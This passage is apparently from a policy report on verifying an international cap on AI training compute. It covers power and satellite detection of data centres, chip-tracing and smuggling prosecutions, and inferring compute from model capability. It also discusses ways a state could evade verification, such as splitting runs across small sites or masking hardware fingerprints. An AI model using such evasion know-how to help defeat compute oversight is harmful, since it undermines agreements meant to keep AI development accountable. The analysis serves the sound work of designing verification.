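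The threshold may also be optimistic. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, according to Epoch AI, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Recognising a data centre in a picture of the right place is also much easier than searching a country for one. The Federation of American Scientists' analyst, who has years of experience with such images, doubts that even very large data centres can always be found without some prior idea of where they are. Epoch AI usually starts from a news report, a company announcement or a permit before turning to the pictures, and a state with a secret site would publish none of these.

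Still, open sources cover much of the world's AI computing capacity. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46% of it, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* describes one of the smaller entries, with 16 megawatts and about 20,000 H100-equivalents, where analysts could count 17 cooling units on the roof of a building still under construction. But the catalogue gives priority to the largest sites and is mostly American, so a Chinese data centre is not suspicious just because it isn't listed.

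A state can hide a site by building underground, generating its own electricity or disguising the waste heat, though each measure costs money and involves more people who might talk. Because these measures are available, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites even of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart worry more about many small sites working together. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would draw about 6 megawatts apiece, below the threshold for Clymer's program, and could together reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, or 38 if the split made the run 30% slower. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips from the factory onwards than rely on finding the buildings.

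### Innocent causes of a large load

Many businesses need a lot of power day and night. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts per site, which is enough to run about 60,000 H100s. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals also run around the clock. A picture of the building may rule out some of these, but a cryptocurrency mine is a data centre and needs much the same substations and cooling.

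Most data centres do work other than AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that AI used less than a fifth of data centres' electricity, a share that has presumably grown since. Researchers estimated in 2023 that there were 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, but thought this was probably too low, partly because they had missed Chinese ones. When innocent sites outnumber secret ones by hundreds to one, even a careful search will mostly turn up innocent sites.

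Military and intelligence computing is a harder case, because even an innocent accused party may have good reason not to explain the electricity use. A site that runs classified networks would have guards, an uninformative name and perhaps no public permits, which would also fit a hidden training run. Scher and Thiergart note that a duty to list every data centre above, say, 5 megawatts would cover such sites, and that governments may refuse to allow inspections of them.

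A large load is better evidence when it contradicts something the accused has said. Wasil and colleagues give the example of economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suspected that the growth figures were too high. The Federation of American Scientists describes a similar discrepancy at an AI data centre in Memphis. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. The discrepancy could be found without knowing what the chips were computing, because the permit covered turbines, which could be counted from the air.

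But a contradiction can also have an innocent explanation. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. A satellite picture from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was still not clearly complete in August. The company may have exaggerated its progress or meant something else by "steel structures". An agreement that used declarations as a baseline would have to define its terms precisely, or the parties would spend their time on discrepancies like this one.

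### Training and serving a model use the same chips

Even if the accuser correctly identifies an AI data centre, the chips there may be doing inference rather than training, or both at once for different customers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of one site in Memphis. At many other sites, outsiders do not know who rents the chips or how many they rent.

Images can provide evidence that a building is running. Epoch AI judged from images that the buildings on the Huawei campus were running because their cooling fans were blurred by motion, and in one case because water vapour had condensed above the towers.

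Such pictures don't show how fast the fans were spinning, and so don't show how hard the chips were working. They are also infrequent. The timeline for the campus has entries for 7 June and 18 August 2026, and the 72 days between them would have been just long enough for the 41,000 H100-equivalents running in June to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Nothing suggests that they did, and no treaty would have forbidden it, but an accuser with the same pictures could not tell whether they had.

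Better electricity data would help only a little. Chips training a model send each other results in a distinctive pattern, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this traffic stays on the site's internal network. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could mislead anyone who tried to infer the type of work from power use alone. They think the method might work if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because the inspectors could then learn how each kind of work affects power use on that particular hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes installing power meters inside the data centre and having inspectors compare the readings with the work the operator had declared. That method still has unsolved technical problems, and it requires the accused to cooperate.

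Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres and accounting for known ones as separate tasks. Electricity use seen from outside helps mainly with the first. If the accused has declared a site and says it serves a chatbot, both sides would expect a high and steady load, so the load gives the accuser almost no reason to suspect training instead. The same load, together with a row of cooling towers, would justify an urgent question if the accused had called the site a furniture warehouse.

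### How the signal compares with a seismic one

An explosion is over in an instant, but a training run lasts for weeks or months, and building the data center takes even longer. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts construction of OpenAI's very large site in Abilene, Texas, at about two years and a few thousand workers. An accuser therefore has many chances to look and can ask questions before the model is finished. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, counts this among the reasons for monitoring computation. However, power use doesn't show when the violation occurs. Seismologists could all search their records for 09:18 GMT on 22 June 2020, but a training run draws the same power just before and just after it passes 10^26 FLOP.

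Once somebody has found a data centre, its location is a smaller problem than it was for the two Lop Nur events, whose coordinates were nearly 60 kilometres apart. The parties could agree on the building's position to within a few metres, but they would argue about what it was for.

The ratio of P to S waves often separates an explosion from an earthquake, but nobody has found a comparable test that can separate training from inference from outside a data centre. Unlike an undersea earthquake, however, an innocent electrical load such as a smelter has an owner who can invite visitors in. The accused also has some control over the innocent loads around a data centre, since it decides which facilities to build near each other.

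Test-ban monitoring has also been tested far more. Daley recounts that an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the CTBT's verification system. The CTBTO's threshold of about 500 tonnes comes from a working network, while the 10-megawatt figure comes from one program and a small sample.

A nuclear test leaves a cavity and damaged rock, which are evidence of the explosion itself. Years after a training run, the building, electricity bills and archived satellite pictures can still show that a large number of chips was running, but the same evidence would remain if the chips had been answering customers' questions instead.

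## Missing chips and what smuggling cases prove

An accuser who cannot find a hidden data centre can try to trace the chips it would need. A factory makes the chips, a seller invoices them and a carrier declares them to customs before anyone switches them on. If factories have made more chips than known owners hold, some of the missing chips may be at a secret site.

### How to count chips

To calculate how many chips are missing, investigators take the number ever made and subtract those that known owners hold and those that have been scrapped.

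Production is the easiest part to count because so few companies can do it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging of AI chips. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Inspectors could check one company's books against another's, since a packaging plant cannot finish more chips than it has memory for. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think a secret factory could make frontier chips today. But China also makes its own AI chips, and a foreign accuser would depend on China for the totals for those chips.

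Sales records connect a chip to its owner. According to Epoch AI figures used by Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to their owners. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million are elsewhere, some held by smaller known companies and some by unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to identify many of these owners and leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is too high to be reassuring, because a million H100-equivalents running at 40% of capacity would pass the model agreement's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in three days.

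Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, so seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a location register. Owners would report each chip's identifier and building, and report again whenever the chip moved. Inspectors could then pick entries at random and ask to see the chips.

Such a register would need to be very accurate for diverted chips to stand out from innocent errors. A state that wants to reach 10^26 FLOP within a year, running its chips at 40% of capacity, needs about 8,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly one in every 2,500 of the world's chips. If that many chips are missing from their registered locations, the chance that n random checks all miss them is (1 − 1/2,500)^n. That chance falls to 5% at about 7,500 checks, which an international inspectorate could probably afford. It would be harder to tell the diverted chips from other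 errors. If 1% of entries were out of date for innocent reasons, 7,500 checks would turn up about 75 innocent errors and three diverted chips.

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that a well-run Chinese effort begun a year before an agreement could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This 80% confidence range assumes that Washington competently carries out the policies the group recommends. If each of today's 20.2 million chips counts as one H100-equivalent, the range is between 20,000 and 280,000 chips. A training run would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 145 days with 20,000 chips and in about ten days with 280,000.

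The estimate comes from modelling and judgement, and the group admits that its members had different intuitions and that the uncertainty is substantial. The word "unambiguous" also matters, because Washington might well hold ambiguous evidence of such a diversion and would then have to decide whether to make an accusation it could not prove.

### Innocent reasons for a gap

Chips go missing from records for ordinary reasons. Companies often buy them before a building is ready and keep them in a warehouse. A company that upgrades may sell its old chips to a dealer, who resells them in small lots, while the register still shows the first owner. When a chip fails under warranty, the manufacturer sends a replacement, so the sales records show two chips but the machine holds only one.

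Owners also throw chips away. If 1% of the world's AI chips failed each year and nobody reported it, about 200,000 chips would be unaccounted for after one year, 25 times as many as a state needs to break the model agreement within a year.

A gap is more suspicious if the missing chips are new. Nobody kept a register when the older chips were sold, so any opening inventory would contain many errors. An agreement could require manufacturers to record every later chip from the factory to the first building that receives it. Losing several thousand of those chips would be much harder to blame on bad bookkeeping.

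### Operation Gatekeeper

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and criminal investigators have traced some of the chips that were exported anyway. In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. The Department of Justice made the case public that December in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips.

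The group falsified shipping documents to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. Hsu and Hao Global also received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. CyberScoop, which obtained the court documents, reports that, according to the plea agreement, the company's customers were Chinese businesses.

Prosecutors charged two more men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, whose cases were still open when the department made its announcement. According to the complaint against Gong, the conspirators bought chips through intermediaries who posed as the real customers, and workers at several American warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and prepared the chips for export as generic computer parts. Prosecutors allege that Yuan helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled chips, agreed to tell them not to mention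 China, and discussed what story might persuade the authorities to release a detained shipment. Relabelling like this would defeat a location register that relied on labels, so the register would need an identifier built into the chip.

The department did not disclose how many chips were involved or what clue started the investigation. At about $31,000 per H100, the price Scher and colleagues use, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips. If all of them had been installed in one building and used to train one model, reaching 10^26 FLOP would have taken about 19 months. Hsu pleaded guilty in less time than that, a year after the first known export and five months after the last.

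### Singapore's server fraud case

Singapore's law minister told reporters in March 2025 that the country's investigation began with a tip-off and without a request from the United States, according to a transcript published by the Ministry of Home Affairs. Police arrested nine people in raids in late February and seized paper and electronic records, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Singapore charges 3 for fraud reportedly linked to Nvidia chips*. Prosecutors charged three of them with fraud the next day.

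The alleged crime was lying to the companies that sold the servers. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) sets out the charges. Prosecutors say that between November 2023 and February 2025, officers of the Aperia group of companies falsely told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user. The main evidence is therefore what the buyers wrote to their suppliers.

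The police also investigated the money. In July 2026 prosecutors added money-laundering charges. By then the police had frozen a house worth about 55 million Singapore dollars and seized about 1 million more in bank accounts. The investigation had also grown well beyond the original defendants. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) mentions inquiries into 22 individuals and companies.

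Prosecutors put the transactions at $390 million (The Star, *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*, 2025). That would buy about 12,000 H100s at the same price, enough to pass 10^26 FLOP in eight months. But the minister said only that the servers could contain restricted Nvidia chips. Investigators had traced the servers to Malaysia and were still trying to find out where they went next (The Star, *Singapore adds charges against men suspected of server fraud*, 2025). In July 2026, 17 months after the raids, The Straits Times reported that the cases were still pending.

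The prosecutors may be able to win without knowing where the servers are. They have to show that the defendants lied about the end user, but they don't have to identify the real one. An AI agreement could likewise make a false statement about chips a violation in itself, so an accuser would not have to prove what the chips were used for.

### Megaspeed

The inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, involves far more hardware, but much less is certain. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks through public records, estimates that the company imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

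In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. A month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and federal agents visited the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026).

In November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, into Malaysia, according to Malaysian trade records found by Bloomberg. Bloomberg also found that the figure Nvidia had given US officials for sales through its hardware partners was 50,000 chips too low. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises both findings. Fifty thousand H100-equivalents would pass the model agreement's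 threshold in 58 days, so this discrepancy alone is large enough to hide a violation several times over.

In November 2025 Nvidia said its inventory checks had found everything in place, and in December it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. Storage is a plausible innocent explanation, since Megaspeed was buying billions of dollars' worth of chips. But Nvidia did not say how many chips it had found, so outsiders cannot tell whether the warehouses account for the whole gap. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia had also sold the chips, so it had an interest in finding nothing wrong.

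Singapore was running its own investigation, described in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The police knew that the servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia and wanted to know whether someone had sent them on from there. In February 2026 they concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Huang had committed any offence over the declarations. However, they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role in the company, so they issued her a warning and barred her from returning.

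Malaysia, the chips' last known location, began checking even later. Megaspeed's Malaysian unit had reportedly received more than 200 shipments of restricted technology between June 2024 and June 2025, but Malaysia had not opened an investigation by 10 November 2026 (Chuah, 2026, *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*). Three days later, the trade ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether the chips had left the country again. It also denied that it had ever cleared the company (AsiaOne, 2026, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*).

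On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist, the Entity List. They now need a licence for any item under US export rules, which the department will normally refuse. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips, but did not claim that a diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The next day Singapore's prime minister said his country would keep investigating, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Megaspeed says it has cooperated with the US authorities and hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its chips.

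After two years, with access to the seller's records and an interview with the chief executive, the US government was willing to act on a risk but had not publicly shown that any chips reached China. It may do so if the criminal investigation leads to charges.

### The Supermicro charges and some smaller finds

The biggest prosecution of 2026 concerns servers made by Supermicro, an American company. In March federal prosecutors announced the arrest of its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, whom they accuse of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to send Supermicro servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Liaw had pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors had not named Supermicro itself in the case. At H100 prices, $2.5 billion would buy 80,000 chips, though newer chips cost more. A cluster of 80,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^26 FLOP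 in about five weeks, so if the charges are true, smugglers can move chips on the scale a quick hidden run would need.

Within days, before any trial, senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks wrote to the commerce secretary (Reuters, *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators*, 2026). Their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), urged the department to pause or reconsider all active export licences for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China and for intermediaries in Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore.

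Other cases are much smaller. Fortune also mentions two alleged attempts that the authorities stopped, one involving ten supercomputers with H100s and the other involving 50 H200s. The US government said in November 2026 that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

Researchers without legal powers have also found some diverted chips. C4ADS searched trade data and found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips within about six months, often inside larger contracts. C4ADS thinks these totals almost certainly understate the real flow. The court cases support that, since Hsu's chips alone were worth about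 ten times as much as everything found in the two searches.

### From a purchase to a forbidden run

To prove that missing chips were used to violate the model agreement, an accuser must show that they were bought, shipped, received in the accused state, installed, connected into one cluster (or a few that worked together) and used for an undeclared run above 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how far through these six steps the four main investigations got.

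| Link | Evidence that could prove it | Where the cases stand |
|---|---|---|
| Bought | Invoices, end-user statements, payments | Admitted in Gatekeeper; not in dispute for Megaspeed; false statements about the end user alleged in Singapore |
| Shipped | Customs and carriers' records | Admitted in Gatekeeper; traced as far as Malaysia in Singapore's case and for Megaspeed; alleged for the Supermicro servers |
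| Arrived | Import records, receipts, the buyer's books | Sales to Chinese businesses admitted in Gatekeeper; alleged or unknown in the others |
| Installed | Chip identifiers read on site | Disputed for Megaspeed; not at issue in the others |
| Connected | Network plans, orders for cables and switches | Not at issue |
| Used for a forbidden run | Computer logs, saved copies of the model, witnesses | Not at issue |

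The bottom rows are empty because the prosecutors didn't need to prove the later links. Smuggling is a crime whatever the buyer does with the chips, and Singapore's fraud charges depend on what the defendants told their suppliers. Nobody tried to prove the later links, so these investigations don't show how hard that would be.

An accuser who has evidence for only the early links has to guess at the rest. Suppose customs records prove that 10,000 H100s left Malaysia for the accused state. The accuser might estimate a 90% chance that they arrived, then a 70% chance that the recipient installed them rather than storing or reselling them, a 50% chance that they went into one cluster, and a 20% chance that the cluster carried out a forbidden run. Multiplied together, these give about 6%. But multiplying several cautious guesses can produce a number that is much too low. Somebody who smuggles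 10,000 chips in one order probably wants them in one place, and from the same records a more suspicious analyst could defend 95%, 90%, 90% and 50%, which give 38%.

Installed chips must also be connected to work together on a training run, and smuggled chips may end up with dozens of unrelated buyers. The 56 chips that C4ADS found would need 143 years to reach 10^26 FLOP even if all the universities pooled them. Even a large total of smuggled chips is weak evidence of a hidden training run unless the accuser also knows how many went to the same buyer.

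Secrecy is also weak evidence of a hidden training run while American export controls remain in force. A Chinese company that wants chips for an ordinary chatbot has to hide the purchase from the US government, just as a secret training project would. If an agreement allowed open sales to declared sites, honest buyers would have no reason to use a sham company, and a buyer who used one would look much more suspicious.

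The drafters can also reduce how much the accuser has to prove. The model agreement requires the accuser to show that a training run took place, but under the 16-chip limit that Scher and colleagues propose, it would only have to show that the chips were installed together.

### What a court can obtain and an accuser cannot

Investigators solved the Gatekeeper case, and made progress in the Singapore one, largely because they could get to the suspects and their papers. The Singapore police could search offices, seize computers, block the sale of a house and take away a passport. American prosecutors could arrest people and give a defendant facing ten years in prison a reason to plead guilty. Much of the evidence in these cases consists of messages, bank transfers and false forms, which satellites could not have photographed.

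A state that accuses another has none of these powers on the other's territory. It cannot search a Chinese or American data centre, question the engineers under threat of prosecution or order the operator to keep its logs. The accused government can do these things, but it may have ordered the run itself.

The accuser does have power over companies at home. The United States could ask Nvidia for its sales records and trace payments that reached an American account. Its evidence is therefore likely to be stronger on how the chips were bought and shipped than on how they were used afterwards. Yet of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two include measures to detect illegal chip trade, and only two include financial intelligence, although evidence of payments helped build the cases in Houston and Singapore.

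Even friendly governments can struggle to get records from each other. Singapore needed information from Supermicro in the United States to find out where the Megaspeed servers had gone, but the company gave only limited cooperation. Singapore raised this with the American authorities on 7 July 2025 and has repeated the request several times since that September. The Ministry of Home Affairs said Singapore had still received only limited help by 12 November 2026. None of the six other people under investigation had been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

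Singapore's request had been outstanding for 16 months, even though the two governments were investigating the same company and neither was accusing the other. 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach the threshold in less than ten months. In a dispute over a hidden run, the accuser would be asking a rival for records that might prove the rival guilty. An agreement that relies on chip records should therefore require the parties to exchange sales and customs data routinely, before anyone is under suspicion.

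## A sudden capability jump as a ground for suspicion

A model's performance can also reveal a hidden run. If a laboratory that seems to own few chips releases a model as good as one that a rival trained on 100,000 chips, the accuser may suspect that somebody left chips or a whole training run undeclared. This evidence appears only after the run is over, and only if the accused releases the model or visibly uses it. The accuser also has to estimate the training computation from the model's performance, which is much less reliable than estimating it from the chips used.

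### From test scores back to FLOP

Models trained with more computation generally score higher on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. But developers don't all use the same benchmarks, so to compare models, analysts have to put them on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimated both from the data. On their scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year.

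They then related capability to computation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here C is capability, F is the training computation in FLOP, k is how much capability extra computation adds, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama family, comparing models of different sizes trained with the same methods within each generation. The average k was 0.168, but the values for the three generations ranged from 0.12 to 0.20.

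An accuser can use this formula in reverse to estimate a run's computation from the model's score. Suppose the accused declared a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and its next model scores 0.3 points higher. If its methods stayed the same, the new run used e^(0.3/k) times as much computation. That is 4.5 times if k is 0.20 and 12 times if k is 0.12, so the run used between 2.2 × 10^26 and 6.1 × 10^26 FLOP. An undeclared run of either size breaks the model agreement. But Ho and colleagues also estimate that better methods add about 0.3 points a year with no extra computation, so ordinary progress explains the whole jump if the two models are a year apart.

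### How fast the requirement falls

The computation needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold each year. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 for this factor, mostly because k is so uncertain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The table applies these rates to a case in which an accuser knows that one developer needed 10^27 FLOP to reach a certain capability, and then sees the accused match it.

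| Time since the first model | Falls 3× a year | Falls 6× a year | Falls 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.8 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^23 |

A capability jump is most informative when the accused matches a rival quickly. If the accused catches up within six months, every rate in the table implies a run above 10^26 FLOP. If it takes two years, the estimates differ by a factor of 400 and the accuser can conclude very little.

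Training efficiency may not improve at a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates for 2017 to 2023 to two changes: the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. The benefit of both depends on the scale of the run. An accuser who applied a rate from the largest American runs to a small Chinese cluster could therefore be badly wrong, even with perfect data on the American runs.

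### Other ways to get a better model

A developer can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The new model's abilities then come mostly from another developer's computation, so Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate. The drafters of the model agreement would have to decide whether to count the stronger model's training run toward the distilled model's computation. If they do, a small laboratory could pass the threshold by distilling a large laboratory's model.

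Models can also do more computation for each answer. Reasoning models work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they reply, and in Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A forecast made in September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's progress. Daley points out that such methods can add capabilities without a new training run. An accuser who can use the model may be able to compare it with others at the same computation per answer, but if the accused publishes only scores, outsiders cannot tell how much computation was used to get them.

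Scores can also rise more than ability does. A developer may train on questions much like those in a public benchmark, or concentrate on the subjects it covers. Even without such tuning, developers' models have different strengths. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that uses images. Testing the model on unpublished questions and a wide range of benchmarks would reduce this problem, but the accuser would need access to the model.

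Ho and colleagues also tested whether their scale could reveal a sudden acceleration. In simulations where every developer's rate of progress doubled, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. In simulations of steady progress, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend it only for flagging cases that deserve a closer look. On the real data, the method showed that the rate of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, but this change was across the frontier and is not evidence against any one developer.

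### DeepSeek's figures

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model it said performed about as well as leading American ones. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million chip-hours for the full training, on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same 16-bit arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the training cost $5.576 million.

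The computing time DeepSeek reported for V3 looked low. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta had released only five months earlier. Llama took 30.84 million hours on H100s and performed about as well as V3 or worse. At the average rate of improvement, sixfold a year, five months of progress would cut the requirement by a factor of about two, but DeepSeek reported a factor of 11. An accuser who relied on the average rate would have suspected that DeepSeek was hiding most of its computation.

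V3's design explains most of the difference. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, about 11 times as many. DeepSeek published V3's parameters, so outsiders could check this part of the explanation.

They could also check whether the reported chip-hours were enough. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, two to compute the model's output and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run needed about

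6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

At the full 16-bit speed, the chips could have supplied

2.788 million × 3,600 seconds × 990 trillion = 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP

The run therefore needed about 33% of the chips' 16-bit capacity, which is ordinary for a large run. DeepSeek did some of the arithmetic at the faster 8-bit precision, so the run needed a smaller share of the capacity actually available. The dates fit too, since 2,048 chips would take 57 days to supply that many chip-hours.

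This makes the reported run plausible, but DeepSeek supplied both the token count and the hours. A claim of 45 trillion tokens in the same hours would have looked wrong, because the chips would have had to run at 100% of their 16-bit speed. But if DeepSeek had used three times as many tokens and hours as it reported, the check would still have come out at 33%.

The check also doesn't show that DeepSeek made no other runs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that its $5.6 million cost figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data, so newspaper readers who took it as the cost of building V3 from scratch were mistaken.

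### The claims against DeepSeek

In early 2025 critics claimed that DeepSeek held far more chips than it had disclosed. The published figures could be accurate even if that was true, because the V3 report describes one cluster and one run, and a company with 20,000 chips can train a model on 2,048 of them. If DeepSeek had another 18,000 chips and ran them just as efficiently for the same 57 days, the extra computation would have been about 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. That would be a serious amount to leave undisclosed, but still well below the model agreement's threshold. Training V3 took about a thirtieth of that threshold, though more than three times what Scher and colleagues would allow.

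*Rethinking LLM Advancement* mentions the doubts about DeepSeek's figures and quotes the company's chief executive as saying in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The remark is consistent with a shortage of chips, but a company with a secret stock would have had no reason to say anything else.

OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained text written by those models. The distillation described in the V3 report is from DeepSeek's own R1 series of reasoning models. If true, OpenAI's accusation would weaken the accusation of hidden computation, because the more V3 owed to another company's model, the less hidden computation is needed to explain how good it was. Outsiders can't settle either accusation without an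 audit of DeepSeek's chips and training data.

### New evidence in 2026

In July 2026 the US government made a similar accusation against another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. According to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026), the government said that Moonshot had bought systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from China, and had rented time on foreign clouds to train its models. Renting abroad matters for a treaty because the accused's own data centres could pass every inspection while the run took place in a third country.

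Technical evidence followed in November. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined the published parameters of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies. Training changes a model's parameters from their starting values, but traces of those values can survive. The investigators recovered such traces and looked for the hardware and settings that would reproduce them. Six models released since April 2026 matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The investigators confirmed the match on real Blackwell chips for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

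The pattern is better evidence than a high test score, because neither clever algorithms nor distillation would produce it. But it concerns only the chips that created the starting values. Unemployment Labs says it supports but doesn't prove the conclusion that Blackwells also did the training. Nor does it show how many chips a company used or for how long, which are the facts that would decide a dispute under the model agreement. Even if a company has the chips, it may not have smuggled them. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials worried Chinese firms had acquired them through overseas subsidiaries.

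The method would be most useful where the accused had declared which chips it used, since a mismatch would contradict that declaration. But it requires the model's parameters, which a state with a secret model would be unlikely to publish. Now that the method is public, a careful violator could also generate the starting values on an older chip.

An accuser may also have reasons to keep quiet. Morales (2026), in *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List*, relays a report that Washington planned to blacklist DeepSeek for supporting China's military and intelligence services, and that the White House held off to avoid raising tensions. Other states should therefore not assume that a silent accuser is satisfied.

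### The dispute over Soviet test yields

The United States spent more than a decade making similar inferences about Soviet nuclear tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotonnes, and both countries said they had observed it since 1976, although neither had ratified it. Everyone agreed that the Soviet nuclear explosions had taken place. The dispute was about their size, which American analysts had to work out from seismic magnitudes.

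They relied mainly on explosions of known yield in Nevada. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the formula for large explosions there as

log10(Y) = 1.25 × mb − 4.95

where Y is again the yield in kilotonnes and mb the P-wave magnitude. But hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of a P wave's energy, while the older, colder rock under the Soviet test sites lets it through. A Soviet explosion therefore looked bigger from a distance than an American one of the same yield. The United States had met this problem at home. In 1965 it set off an 80-kilotonne device in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotonnes, as van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, recount.

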